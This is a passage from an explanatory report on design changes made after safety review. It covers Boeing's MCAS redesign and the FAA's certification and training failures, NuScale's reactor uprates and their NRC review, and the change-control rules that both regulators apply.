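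Boeing's authorised employees could have alerted the FAA. The House committee's staff found that one of them was among those at Boeing who raised concerns about MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated activations. Neither the employee nor Boeing told the FAA about these concerns, because no rule specifically required them to.

Boeing's procedures made it harder for its authorised engineers to contact the FAA's experts, because they had to try to resolve questions inside Boeing's organisation first. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found signs that these engineers were under undue pressure from conflicting priorities. The reviewers thought delegation could be safe with enough FAA involvement, and that such involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design.

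### The training ruling

The FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group sets the training that pilots need when they move to a new version of an aircraft they already fly. It uses five levels, from A, the least demanding, to E. Level B generally means a few hours of lessons on a computer or tablet, while Level D generally requires a full-flight simulator.

Boeing had promised airlines a cheap transition to the 737 MAX. Prosecutors put the company's saving from avoiding simulator training at $243.6 million in the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), a settlement in which Boeing admitted to detailed facts. In December 2014, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the plane wrote that if the company lost Level B training, he would be blamed for costing it "tens of millions of dollars". His team was responsible for giving the FAA's training officials the information they needed.

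In June 2015, Boeing's chief technical pilot and colleagues told FAA officials that MCAS could operate only in a high-speed wind-up turn, which was correct at the time. On 30 March 2016, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The House committee's staff pointed out that Boeing made the request only hours after programme leaders approved the redesign.

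The timing of the request does not prove that whoever made it knew about the redesign, though it looks suspicious. Messages from November 2016 suggest that the chief technical pilot learned of the wider speed range only then. The FAA official who agreed to the removal of the description believed that MCAS still had its original design. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that no formal process required specialists in certification, operations and human behaviour to agree before Boeing removed the description. Such a process might have brought together the people changing MCAS and the people deciding what pilots should know about it.

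The FAA issued its provisional Level B ruling on 16 August. The ruling assumed there would be no significant system changes, but the redesign had already made that assumption false. The FAA's training officials relied on Boeing's technical pilots to tell them about relevant changes, and the technical pilots relied on Boeing's engineers. In their messages, the technical pilots said nobody had told them that MCAS now worked at low speed.

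On 15 November, the chief technical pilot noticed MCAS operating at low speed while he was flying a simulator. He told a colleague that it was "running rampant in the sim on me" and that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it was not a lie, because no one had told them. A senior engineer then confirmed that MCAS could operate outside the high-speed turn.

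At that point the mistake was still easy to correct. An FAA training official asked the chief technical pilot about the simulator flight, but he concealed what he had learned, as Boeing later admitted. Two days after the flight, the FAA sent Boeing a draft of its training report. On 22 November, Boeing returned it with the chief technical pilot's proposal to delete a reference to MCAS, on the grounds that it operated "outside normal operating envelope". He repeated the request in January 2017. The FAA removed all mention of MCAS and published the report in July, four months after certifying the aircraft.

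MCAS now worked at ordinary flying speeds, so the reason for leaving it out no longer applied. The FAA's training officials learned of the change only after the Lion Air crash.

### Who knew about the change

Boeing said it repeatedly told the FAA about the MCAS change, while FAA engineers said they did not know about it. Both statements can be true, because different officials received different information.

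| Group | What it knew |
|---|---|
| FAA flight-test staff | Test pilots knew of the change by summer 2016 |
| Key FAA certification engineers | Told the inspector general that they did not know of the redesign |
| The engineer who reviewed the safety assessment | Did not know of the greater authority when he recommended delegation |
| FAA training officials | Learned of the wider speed range after the October 2018 crash |
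| Boeing's two technical pilots | Knew of low-speed operation by 15 November 2016 |

The facts that Boeing admitted to the Department of Justice include disclosure to airworthiness staff, but not which of them knew. Flight-test staff work on airworthiness, so the admission would be true if Boeing had informed them but not every certification engineer.

The accounts may also refer to different parts of the redesign. The admitted facts mainly concern the wider speed range, whereas the engineer who recommended delegation did not know that MCAS could now move the tail four times as far. An official could have learned that MCAS now worked at low speed without learning of this greater authority. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that FAA technical staff would not have learned about MCAS's sensor inputs or the limits on its authority from the certification documents. It said that the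 information about MCAS was so fragmented, and the people who received it so disconnected from each other, that its importance was difficult to recognise.

After the crashes, Boeing and the FAA's engineers each had reasons to favour their own version. Boeing benefited from showing that it had informed the regulator, and prosecutors cited its disclosure to airworthiness staff as one reason not to impose an independent monitor on the company. FAA engineers had an interest in showing that they had not overlooked a known danger. The failure to update the documents is firmer evidence than either side's recollections because the international reviewers could check it.

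### The criminal case

Prosecutors charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiring to defraud the United States by deceiving the training officials. They did not allege that Boeing had obtained the airworthiness approval by fraud. Boeing agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion. About 70% was compensation for airlines, $500 million was for the families of the people killed, and $243.6 million was a criminal penalty. In return, prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if Boeing met its obligations for three years. They also concluded that the misconduct was neither widespread nor the work of senior management.

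Mark Forkner, the former chief technical pilot, denied wrongdoing, and a Texas jury acquitted him of fraud in March 2022. The verdict did not cancel Boeing's admissions, which bound the company but not Forkner.

The Justice Department said in May 2024 that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal in December. In May 2025, a new agreement with the department let Boeing avoid prosecution and required it to pay or invest about $1.1 billion. The judge criticised this agreement but dismissed the case at the government's request on 6 November 2025. Relatives of the victims challenged the dismissal in a federal appeals court.

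### How much did the late change explain?

The FAA had treated MCAS as a minor matter well before March 2016. Boeing had indicated early in development that MCAS would rarely activate, so the agency did not review it in detail, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). The 2013 plan to present MCAS as an addition to Speed Trim also tended to make it seem minor. In a letter to the inspector general, DeFazio and Larsen, the Democrats who led the House investigation, wrote that at least one Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA had been involved in that plan.

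The 2012 simulator result is even harder to explain by drift, because it came more than three years before the redesign and showed that a slow response could be catastrophic with the early version of MCAS. The assumed reaction time was older than that result. Boeing had also carried over assumptions from earlier aircraft about how crews would handle a false angle-of-attack reading. It did not formally check them, even though such a reading did not activate MCAS on those aircraft.

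The FAA had worried that the many differences between the 737 MAX and the older model might together require more than Level B training, even if each was small. Boeing answered that there was no precedent for considering the combined effect and that FAA guidance did not require it. The FAA accepted this answer on 26 January 2016, two months before the MCAS redesign.

The redesign removed the G-force condition, which made the accidents possible in the form they took. The older assumptions and the small role that Boeing had assigned to MCAS made the new danger easy to miss, which helps explain why nobody reassessed the system thoroughly.

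The investigators disagreed more about the nature of the failure than about these facts. The House committee's Democratic staff blamed Boeing for faulty assumptions and concealment, and the FAA for "grossly insufficient oversight" and being too close to the company. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2021) found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA still had a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. If so, stricter compliance with that process would not have been enough. The deception of the training officials was a separate failure, which this finding does not excuse.

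### Would an updated document have been enough?

An updated safety assessment would have given FAA engineers the correct figures for MCAS's authority and speed range, but that might not have been enough to make them reject the design. Boeing still rated the hazard as major and assumed pilots would respond within four seconds, which was consistent with Boeing's reading of the FAA's guidance. An engineer who accepted the rating and the assumption could have approved the stronger version, or delegated its approval, even with accurate figures.

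The Joint Authorities Technical Review was more optimistic. It believed that if FAA specialists had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have demanded a special analysis, because Boeing was using the stabiliser in a new way to change the feel of the control column. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator. But the early version of MCAS used the stabiliser for the same purpose, so by this reasoning the FAA should have asked for the analysis before the redesign, and the missing update was only part of the problem.

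Even when people within the FAA knew of a problem, the agency did not always act on it. At least six FAA specialists objected in 2016 to a plan to certify the 737 MAX without better protection for the cable that controls its rudder, the movable panel on the vertical tail. They feared that fragments from a failed engine could cut the cable. A panel of FAA experts agreed in January 2017 that the plan did not meet the minimum level of safety. FAA managers accepted the design against the recommendations of at least 18 agency officials, by the House committee's count.

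In January 2019, after the first crash, FAA engineers began their first detailed analysis of MCAS, and several said they had never before had a full picture of how it worked. Boeing was by then redesigning the software under FAA supervision and aimed to finish by 12 April. The aircraft continued to carry passengers until 13 March, three days after the second crash. Better information had led to a safer design, but too late to prevent that crash. The same information in 2016, before any airline was flying the aircraft, could have led to a redesign without putting passengers at risk.

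An update would have mattered more directly to the training officials, because they had based their ruling partly on the old description of MCAS. They would have had to reconsider both the ruling and the decision to leave MCAS out of the manual. They might have kept Level B and added a description of MCAS to the manual.

That would have helped crews recognise an activation, but probably not recover from every one. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots a procedure for unwanted tail movement. The Ethiopian Airlines crew apparently used the cutout switches as the procedure required, but by then the tail was badly out of position. The international reviewers found that the standard simulator course did not specifically teach pilots to recognise and correct this condition, or warn them how much harder the manual trim wheel is to turn at high speed.

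## How did NuScale's reactor come to be certified at one power and offered at another?

NuScale raised its reactor's power twice while the NRC was still certifying the original design. It announced both increases publicly and submitted a separate application for the more powerful version. In January 2023, the NRC certified a module that produces 50 megawatts of electricity, and in May 2025 it approved a 77-megawatt module. Unlike the FAA officials who relied on old descriptions of MCAS, the NRC knew about the change and reviewed it. But it finished certifying the 50-megawatt module long after NuScale's first customer had stopped planning to use it.

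### How the module works

NuScale's module is a small pressurised-water reactor, the most common type of nuclear reactor. Its core heats water under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. Large reactors of this type pump the water around, but NuScale's relies on natural circulation. Hot water is lighter than cold water, so it rises from the core through a central column, then gives up its heat as it flows down past the steam generators and back to the core. The steam generators are coils of tubes in which a separate supply of water boils into steam that drives a turbine.

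A steel vessel holds the core and the steam generators. It stands inside a second steel vessel, the containment, which is partly submerged in a pool. If the reactor loses cooling water, valves release steam into the containment. The steam condenses on the cool steel wall and the water returns to the core. According to NuScale Power's safety analysis (2022), the pool holds enough water to cool the modules for at least 72 hours, and the safety systems need no electricity.

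### What higher power does to the module

The 50-megawatt module's core produces 160 megawatts of heat, and the 77-megawatt module's core produces 250, which is 56% more. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, at first about 6% or 7% of its full output. That is roughly 10 megawatts for the original module and 16 for the new one, and the pool has to absorb it without pumps.

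Higher power also changes the circulation. The density difference that drives the flow is roughly proportional to the temperature rise across the core, and the friction that resists the flow grows with roughly the square of its speed. The heat that the water carries away is proportional to the flow multiplied by the temperature rise. In a loop of fixed shape, it follows that:

- flow grows with the cube root of power (power^1/3)
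- temperature rise grows with power^2/3

A 56% increase in power therefore gives only about 16% more flow, and the water heats up about 35% more as it passes through the core. These are rough estimates, because NuScale also changed other parts of the design.

Hotter water needs a higher pressure to stay liquid. NuScale raised the operating pressure to 2,000 pounds per square inch, which led it to change the design pressures and materials of both vessels, according to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale US460 Small Modular Reactor* (2025). The committee is an expert panel that advises the NRC separately from its staff. The containment is only about 14 feet wide, and a hotter reactor at higher pressure releases more energy into it during an accident.

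The fuel has less margin at higher power. If a fuel rod gives off heat too fast for the water flowing past it, a continuous layer of steam forms on its surface and the rod overheats. NuScale reports an average of 3.9 kilowatts per foot of rod for the 77-megawatt module and 5.4 for a typical large reactor. A core of the same dimensions producing 160 megawatts of heat would average 2.5. The 77-megawatt module's average is still lower than the large reactor's, but its water moves more slowly, so NuScale had to measure how much heat the rods can give off before the steam layer forms, using electrically heated copies of its fuel in laboratory tests.

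More power also changes conditions inside the steam-generator tubes, where the flow can become unstable. Water enters each tube at the bottom and leaves at the top as steam. If the flow into a tube drops briefly, the water boils sooner and fills more of the tube with steam, which changes the resistance to the flow. This change takes time to travel up the tube, so its effect on the incoming water can arrive late and make the flow swing back and forth, or even reverse. These swings, called density wave oscillation, can damage the tubes, which separate the reactor's radioactive water from the steam that drives the turbine. NuScale fitted a narrow flow restrictor at the inlet of each tube to reduce the swings.

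### Two increases in power

NuScale announced its power increases while the original design was going through standard design approval and then certification.

| Date | Event | Electricity per module |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2016 | NuScale applies for certification | 50 MW |
| March 2017 | NRC accepts the application for review | 50 MW |
| 6 June 2018 | NuScale announces its first increase | 60 MW |
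| September 2020 | NRC staff issue a standard design approval | 50 MW |
| 10 November 2020 | NuScale announces its second increase | 77 MW |
| 1 January 2023 | NuScale completes a new application | 77 MW |
| 19 January 2023 | NRC publishes the certification rule | 50 MW |
| 31 July 2023 | NRC accepts the new application for review | 77 MW |
| 29 May 2025 | NRC staff issue a standard design approval | 77 MW |

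The NRC had been reviewing the 50-megawatt design for 14 months when NuScale Power (2018) announced the 60-megawatt rating. The company said the NRC would review the increase separately, without affecting the review in progress. World Nuclear News' *NuScale announces SMR power uprate* reports that NuScale planned to seek a standard design approval for the 60-megawatt version. NuScale replaced that version with the 77-megawatt one before applying, so the 60-megawatt rating never received its own approval.

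The percentages in NuScale's announcements are slightly confusing because they seem to mix electrical and heat output. The company described the first increase as 20%, which matches the rise in electrical output from 50 to 60 megawatts. NuScale Power (2020) described the second as 25%, which matches the rise in heat output from 200 to 250 megawatts reported in a NuScale Power (2020) release about hydrogen production. Electrical output rose 28% in that step, from 60 to 77 megawatts. Heat output rose 25% in the first step too, from 160 to 200 megawatts.

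| Plant | Electricity | Heat |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve 50 MW modules | 600 MW | 1,920 MW |
| Twelve 60 MW modules | 720 MW | 2,400 MW |
| Six 77 MW modules | 462 MW | 1,500 MW |

Six of the new modules produce 77% as much electricity as twelve of the original ones. NuScale had a strong commercial reason to raise the power, since it could sell more electricity from almost the same equipment. In 2018 it estimated that the first increase would cut the cost of a twelve-module plant from $5,000 to about $4,200 per kilowatt. In 2020 it estimated that the second would cut it from $3,600 to about $2,850, though nobody had built a plant to test either estimate.

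### The Utah utilities changed their plans first

NuScale's first customer was Utah Associated Municipal Power Systems (UAMPS), a group of local utilities that planned a plant at Idaho National Laboratory. In 2015 UAMPS intended to build twelve 50-megawatt modules. It later switched to twelve 60-megawatt modules and then, in late June 2021, to six 77-megawatt ones, as Nuclear News' *UAMPS downsizes NuScale SMR plans* (2021) reported. The utilities valued the increase to 77 megawatts because, they told Power Magazine, it "facilitates plant downsizing".

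The NRC published its proposal to certify the 50-megawatt module on 1 July 2021, days after the utilities chose the 77-megawatt one. It took public comments until October and issued the final rule in January 2023.

The utilities cancelled the Utah project in November 2023 because of rising costs and changes in the market, according to Power Magazine's *NuScale’s 77-MWe SMR Clears NRC Review, Sets Stage for First Firm Order*. The NRC had accepted the 77-megawatt application for review less than four months earlier, and NuScale had designed that version largely for the Utah project. A planned plant in Romania would also use six 77-megawatt modules, but as of mid-2025 its backers had not made a final decision to build it. The NRC expects future licence applications to cite the 77-megawatt approval.

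### What the NRC reused and what it examined again

NuScale described the uprated reactor as "essentially the same" module in *NuScale Builds Upon Unparalleled Licensing Progress with Second Standard Design Approval*. The NRC (2025) more cautiously described it as "based, in part," on the certified design. NuScale had kept natural circulation, the pool and the passive cooling systems but changed many of the parts that make them work.

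The emergency cooling valves, for example, changed between the two designs. The certified design has five, three to release steam and two to return water. Each has a blocking device that keeps it closed while the reactor is at high pressure. The 77-megawatt design has four valves, and only the two that return water have the blocking device. NuScale also added flow restrictors to the valves, so that a valve opening by mistake would put less strain on the containment. A reviewer could reuse the principle of the cooling system but had to check how the new valves would behave in an accident.

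The NRC's staff and the advisory committee did what the committee called a "delta" review, concentrating on the higher power and the design changes. The staff also sorted equipment into four groups by whether it had a formal safety role and whether it contributed significantly to risk. The NRC's *Introduction and General Description of the Plant*, the opening chapter of its safety evaluation, explains that staff reviewed equipment most thoroughly when it met both criteria. When equipment met neither, they mainly checked that its failure would not disable a safety function.

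Methods carried over more easily than results. The NRC had already approved reports describing fuel supplier Framatome's methods for analysing fuel, and NuScale submitted a supplement on whether those methods applied to its design. Staff could check that written argument before relying on the older work. The NRC's *Topical Reports for the NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval* lists the supplement as approved. NuScale also used test data from a preliminary fuel design to widen the range of conditions covered by its formula for overheating.

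Other methods needed more work. In February 2020, the NRC had approved NuScale's computer model of accidents that drain cooling water, but NuScale submitted a revised version with the new application. It also submitted new reports on long-term cooling and on when steam-generator oscillations begin.

One of the most important new analyses concerned boron, which NuScale dissolves in the reactor's water to absorb neutrons and help control the nuclear reaction. Steam leaves most of the boron behind, so when the steam condenses and returns to the core, it can dilute the water there enough for the reaction to restart. In the certified design, the core could also return to a power of less than 10% if one control rod stuck late in a fuel cycle. The NRC found that the cooling systems could handle this and exempted the design from the rule it did not meet.

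For the 77-megawatt design, NuScale put extra holes in the central column to mix the water and placed baskets of boron in the containment, where returning water would dissolve it, so the design no longer needed the exemption. The advisory committee noted that the lowest calculated margin against a restart was still small, although NuScale had made several cautious assumptions. Staff ran their own simulations of the mixing and agreed that the reactor would stay shut down. The committee accepted this but recommended that NuScale work out how cautious its assumptions were, and that plant owners show that the margin is sufficient each time they reload fuel.

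The changes slightly raised the estimated frequency of core damage but considerably lowered the estimated frequency of a large radioactive release. The release estimate fell mainly because new restrictors limit how much water can drain through a broken pipe outside the containment. Both estimates remained well within the NRC's goals.

### The steam generator was the hardest problem

The NRC certified the 50-megawatt design with three questions unresolved. The agency lacked details of a shielding wall with large openings for pipes. It could not tell whether a system for monitoring flammable gas after an accident would leak radioactive material. NuScale also had not shown that the steam-generator tubes would survive density wave oscillations.

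The third problem emerged because NuScale weakened its claim about the flow restrictors as it revised its application. According to the NRC's *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification* (2023), NuScale claimed in the second revision that the restrictors ruled out the oscillations. In the third, it claimed that they reduced the oscillations "to acceptable limits", and in a later revision, only that they reduced "the potential" for oscillations. Parts of the staff's safety evaluation still relied on the two earlier claims.

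This was design drift within a single review, although the main change was to the claim about the restrictors. Staff noticed the inconsistency after completing an advanced version of their evaluation. They also found that NuScale had tested the restrictors only with steady forward flow, not with flow that oscillated or reversed. NuScale said in one part of the application that its computer model had been validated for these oscillations, but the part it cited contained no such validation. NuScale corrected the application in June 2020.

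The NRC then left the problem to whichever company first applied for a licence to build the reactor. It considered the issue "isolated" and saw no need to reopen the rest of the review.

Two months after publishing the rule, NRC staff declined to accept the 77-megawatt application for full review because it lacked information on the same oscillations. The NRC's *Acceptance Review of the NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval Application* (2023) identified effects on parts of five chapters and four supporting reports. That is hard to reconcile with calling the issue isolated, although in January the agency was deciding whether its other findings on the 50-megawatt design could stand, and in March whether it had enough information to start reviewing the new design.

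Between July and October 2022, the regulator's staff examined a draft of the application at NuScale's request, looking for missing information and problems that might complicate the review. IEER (2023), a research group critical of the project, counted six issues that staff described to NuScale as challenging or significant, two of which involved the steam generator. IEER argued that NuScale could not have fixed so much before submitting the application at the end of the year.

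The March letter partly supports this criticism. Staff listed 17 other subjects on which they needed more information to plan the review, nine of which had already come up in the draft. They had dealt with some of the subjects for the 50-megawatt design, but the higher power and the design changes could have reduced the safety margins. Staff also named five issues likely to need special attention. Three came directly from design changes: the new steel in each of the two vessels and the restrictors in the emergency valves. By August 2024 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards was following ten such issues.

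Staff began work on the unaffected parts of the application in March 2023, at NuScale's risk, and accepted the whole application in July after the company supplied the missing information. By then NuScale had tested a bundle of 252 steam-generator tubes in Italy, using hot water to heat them as a reactor would. Its earlier tests had used three electrically heated tubes.

Under the NRC's eventual solution, the oscillations could still occur, but operators will monitor the conditions that can cause them, keep the total time spent in those conditions below a set limit and inspect the tubes for damage. The approval relies partly on further evidence that this works, which the committee expects to come from startup and early operation of the first module.

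NuScale also avoided the gas-monitoring problem by adding an oxygen-removing device to each containment, so that flammable gas cannot burn. In its review of the 77-megawatt design, the committee closed its earlier concerns about the gas system, the emergency valves and the restart of the nuclear reaction.

### How much time and money the earlier review saved

The NRC took about 42 months from accepting the 50-megawatt application to approving the design. It took 22 months for the 77-megawatt one, finishing two months ahead of its own target.

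This comparison leaves out the seven months that the new application waited for acceptance, during which staff were already reviewing parts of it.

| Period | 50 MW design | 77 MW design |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance to staff approval | About 42 months | 22 months |
| Completed application to staff approval | About 44 months | About 29 months |
| Acceptance to certification by rule | About 70 months | Not certified |

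The time saved is about a third when measured from the completed application. Including the months that staff spent on the draft in 2022 would reduce the saving a little further.

The advisory committee saved more, holding 70% fewer meetings with NuScale and the staff than it had for the 50-megawatt design and writing one letter instead of 28. It attributed this to having individual members review chapters and look for important changes. That approach depended on the earlier review, which gave members an approved design to compare against. But the NRC had also studied its handling of the first application and looked for ways to work more efficiently, so not all of the time saved came from reusing evidence.

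Nobody has published figures that allow a proper comparison of costs. NuScale said in 2020 that it had spent more than $500 million and two million hours of labour preparing its first application, according to Canary Media's *A small modular nuclear reactor just got US approval*. That includes producing the information for the application, so it is much more than the NRC's review cost. The NRC said that the 77-megawatt review came in under budget but did not give an amount in its announcement. The Department of Energy's *NRC Approves NuScale Power’s Uprated Small Modular Reactor Design* (2025) puts federal support for NuScale's design and licensing at more than $575 million but does not divide it between the two versions.

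### Was the 50-megawatt review wasted?

On a favourable view of this history, the system worked. NuScale announced the change, the NRC did not treat its approval of the old version as approval of the new one, and the earlier work shortened the second review. The review also caught a serious gap in the new application before staff approved anything, and no NuScale reactor was operating in the meantime.

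The Utah utilities planned to use 50-megawatt modules when the NRC began its review. Critics could say that the NRC spent almost six years certifying a reactor that nobody was going to build, but that is too strong for the early years. The technical work that staff completed by 2020 also became the starting point for the 77-megawatt review.

The criticism fits the period after September 2020 better. The NRC staff had approved the design by then, and within two months NuScale was offering a different one. The NRC still spent more than two years turning the approval into a rule. Any company can cite the certified design in a licence application for 15 years, but all known customer plans use the larger module.

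As a result, the certified version has the more binding form of approval but no customer. The 77-megawatt module has only a standard design approval, so the NRC can reopen questions about it more easily when a company applies to build a plant.

Changing the application in 2018 would not clearly have been better. The NRC would have had to redo part of its review for 60 megawatts, a rating NuScale abandoned two years later. Waiting for the final power rating would have avoided the duplication, but NuScale did not know in 2018 that it would reach 77 megawatts. It also learned from the first review about problems with the steam generator, the boron and the valves, which it addressed in the new design.

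## What do aviation and nuclear rules require when a design changes after review?

US nuclear rules specify in advance which parts of a certified reactor design a plant's owner may change alone and which need the NRC's approval to change. Aviation rules rely more on judging how significant each change is. Since 2020, US law has also required airliner makers to tell the FAA when a change affects certain safety information. Both industries use forms of change control, a method for keeping a design consistent with the evidence for its safety.

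### The basic method

Change control starts from a baseline, which is a numbered version of the drawings, software and documents under review. Without a baseline, nobody can say exactly what has changed. For example, investigators could see from Boeing's revision numbers for the MCAS software that the safety assessment was out of date.

The maker logs each proposed change with the reason for it, then works out which safety claims it affects. The second step is the hardest because a change can affect distant parts of the design. If an engineer chooses a heavier valve, for example, the pipe's supports must carry more weight in an earthquake. If the valve also closes more slowly, more water escapes through a broken pipe. Good records link each safety claim to the features and assumptions behind it, so the engineer can look up which claims a new valve affects.

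The maker then applies a re-review trigger, a rule that defines which changes must go back to the reviewer. If the change must go back, the maker waits for approval. If not, the maker can go ahead but should record why, so the regulator can check the decision later. The maker also updates the baseline, and someone confirms that the finished product matches it.

### What the changed product rule covers

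Airworthiness standards get stricter over time, and the FAA's changed product rule determines which edition a new version of an existing aircraft must meet. The FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Extension Charter* (2026) explains that a change, and any area it affects, must normally meet the standards in force when the maker applies for approval. If the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate almost the whole aircraft again, the maker must apply for a new type certificate, as it would for a new design.

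A maker can still use older standards for areas that the change does not affect, where the newer standard would add little safety or be impractical, or if the change is not "significant". A change is significant if the aircraft no longer keeps its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions used to certify it are no longer valid.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review traced part of the rule's difficulty with combined effects to the word "affected". The 737 MAX had the same angle-of-attack sensors as the previous model, and adding MCAS did not alter them, so they counted as neither changed nor affected. However, a false reading from one sensor could now cause MCAS to move the tail. The rule required Boeing to consider how a new function affected existing parts, but not how those parts could affect the new function. The reviewers recommended that certification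 also cover "areas affecting a change".

The rule's drafters intended makers to assume that a change affected the whole aircraft unless they could show otherwise. Boeing instead presented the changes separately and showed that each met the relevant regulation. The FAA's guidance on when an aircraft needs a new type certificate focused on large structural changes and did not treat new software or new crew tasks as substantial. It also had no test for when a basic design, in this case one from 1967, had become too old to support modern safety features. The reviewers wanted mandatory assessments of the whole aircraft, including its crew, during certification.

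This rule compares a new model with its certified predecessor, but Boeing redesigned MCAS between applying for certification and receiving it. Even a better version of the rule would not have covered that redesign. Covering such changes required a duty to report them during the review.

### The disclosure duties of 2020

In the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, Congress required airliner makers to give the FAA details of any system that can change the aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots, including how it can fail. They must also report handling that would not meet the rules without software to correct it. Both requirements would apply to MCAS. The maker has to submit the safety assessment for such a system even if the FAA has delegated other work to the maker's staff.

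The Act also requires a maker to disclose any new information, design change or change of analysis that would "materially alter" what it has already submitted. The FAA must set several milestones during certification to check whether changes have made a system novel or unusual. Flight manuals must describe automatic systems like MCAS and explain what crews should do if the systems fail, so a maker can no longer leave them out.

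These duties would have made it much harder to leave the FAA with an outdated description of MCAS. They still depend on the maker to recognise that a change is material, although the milestones give the FAA a chance to notice a change the maker has dismissed. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million for each knowing violation, less than a hundredth of what prosecutors said Boeing saved by avoiding simulator training. The FAA must also revoke the airline pilot's certificate of anyone who knowingly makes a false statement about these matters on a maker's behalf.

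Congress also restricted delegation. For critical design features, the FAA must now check assumptions about how pilots will behave before it lets a manufacturer's staff review a safety assessment. An FAA specialist should therefore see an assumption such as Boeing's four-second pilot response before the agency delegates the review.

In August 2024 the FAA issued a new rule on system safety assessments, which sets common criteria for systems such as flight controls and engines. The rule keeps the ban on single faults that could cause a catastrophe and also limits the risk from hidden faults, which can go unnoticed for many flights until another failure makes them dangerous. But the manufacturer still decides at the outset how serious each failure would be, so a system rated the way Boeing rated MCAS would still avoid the ban.

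The 2024 rule also does not automatically apply to every new airliner. When a maker develops a new version of an older aircraft, the changed product rule determines which parts must meet the latest standards, and the FAA has not yet updated that rule.

### The update that the FAA has not finished

The United States' *Changed Product Rule Information* (2024), a short paper for an international aviation meeting, explains that the 2020 Act required the FAA to revise how it certifies changed aircraft. The FAA set up the International Authorities Working Group, made up of regulators from several countries, which issued its *Changed Product Rule Recommendations* (2022). The FAA then turned to the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee (2024), an advisory committee drawn from the aviation industry and other interested parties. The committee submitted 14 recommendations in December 2024,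 and the FAA asked for more detail in July 2025.

Broderick reported in *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* that the FAA aimed to finish updating the rule by the end of 2025. It had the same target for new guidance on pilots' reaction times and for a process to tell its engineers when makers change their safety assessments. The agency missed the date for the rule. In late June 2026, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General still listed the update as one of two open recommendations from its 737 MAX audit. The other called for better procedures in the Aircraft Evaluation Group, which sets pilot training.

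The committee delivered its *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* on 8 July 2026. Much of it concerns definitions that could change how often makers must meet newer standards. The committee's 2024 report had defined a "product level change" as one affecting both operational and design characteristics. The international regulators objected that this definition was complicated and could alter the number of changes classed as significant, perhaps lowering it. The committee adopted a simpler one.

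The committee also recommended repeating the search for affected areas. A maker would draw up an initial list, identify the safety requirements that applied to those areas, and expand the list if the requirements involved other parts of the aircraft. This might catch more interactions than a single pass, although the committee proposed putting the method in guidance rather than in the rule.

The FAA has not yet turned the committee's advice into a rule. Its *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* lists no proposal on changed products between the committee's report and mid-September 2026. A separate proposal for airliner standards, which the Department of Transportation describes as deregulatory, would reduce the number of exemptions and special conditions needed for new and changed aircraft, but it would not replace the update that Congress ordered.

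### How the NRC divides a certified design

A reactor's design certification sorts technical information into tiers. The most general commitments are the hardest to change, and most of the detail is easier to change. The table shows what the owner of a plant with a certified design needs before changing each kind of information.

| Information | What it covers | What the owner needs |
|---|---|---|
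| Tier 1 | The main design features and the checks on the finished plant | An exemption from the certification rule, usually with a licence amendment |
| Tier 2* | Details that the NRC has specially marked | A licence amendment |
| Other Tier 2 | The fuller description and safety analysis | No advance approval, unless the change meets a trigger |
| Technical specifications | Operating limits | A licence amendment |

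For ordinary Tier 2 information, the owner must ask the NRC if the change also alters something in the other rows. Otherwise the owner works through a set of questions much like those for operating reactors. The NRC must approve the change in advance if it would:

- cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or consequences of an accident or equipment failure
- make possible a new type of accident, or an equipment failure with a different result
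- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material, such as the metal tubes around the fuel
- depart from a method of analysis described in the approved safety documents

A separate test covers severe accidents, in which the core is badly damaged. During construction, the owner must send the NRC a report every six months on changes it made without prior approval. The reports let inspectors see changes the owner considered too minor to need approval, which gives the NRC some protection if the owner was wrong.

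Builders may depart from the design, so each licence lists inspections, tests and analyses that compare the finished plant with what was approved. Each check has a standard that the plant must meet. The industry calls these checks and standards ITAAC. The owner cannot start operating the plant until the NRC finds that it has met all the standards.

### The AP1000 from certificate to finished plant

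Changes to a certified reactor design can take longer to review than the original design, as happened with the AP1000, a large reactor designed by the American company Westinghouse. The NRC certified the AP1000 in January 2006, less than four years after Westinghouse applied. Westinghouse asked to amend the certified design in May 2007, and that review took more than four and a half years.

The most disputed change concerned the shield building, the outer structure around the steel containment vessel. It blocks radiation, protects the vessel from storms and flying debris, and supports a tank of water that would cool the vessel in an accident. Westinghouse originally planned to use reinforced concrete, but for much of the building it switched to prefabricated panels of concrete between two steel plates, partly in response to a new NRC requirement to assess the effects of a large airliner crash.

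Westinghouse's new structure was intended partly to protect against aircraft impacts, but the change reopened questions about other hazards. In October 2009 the NRC told the company it had not shown that parts of the structure could withstand the loads they had to bear, such as those from earthquakes and storms.

Westinghouse revised the structure and tested samples of it. In 2010, John Ma, an NRC structural engineer, formally dissented from the staff's acceptance of the new design. Ma argued that some of the panels were brittle and could break suddenly instead of bending first. Other NRC staff judged the building strong enough because they expected only low stresses where Westinghouse used those panels. In May 2011, the NRC's chairman announced further questions about the building and about the peak pressure inside the containment. Westinghouse submitted Revision 19 of the design the following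 month, and the NRC published the amended certification on 30 December 2011.

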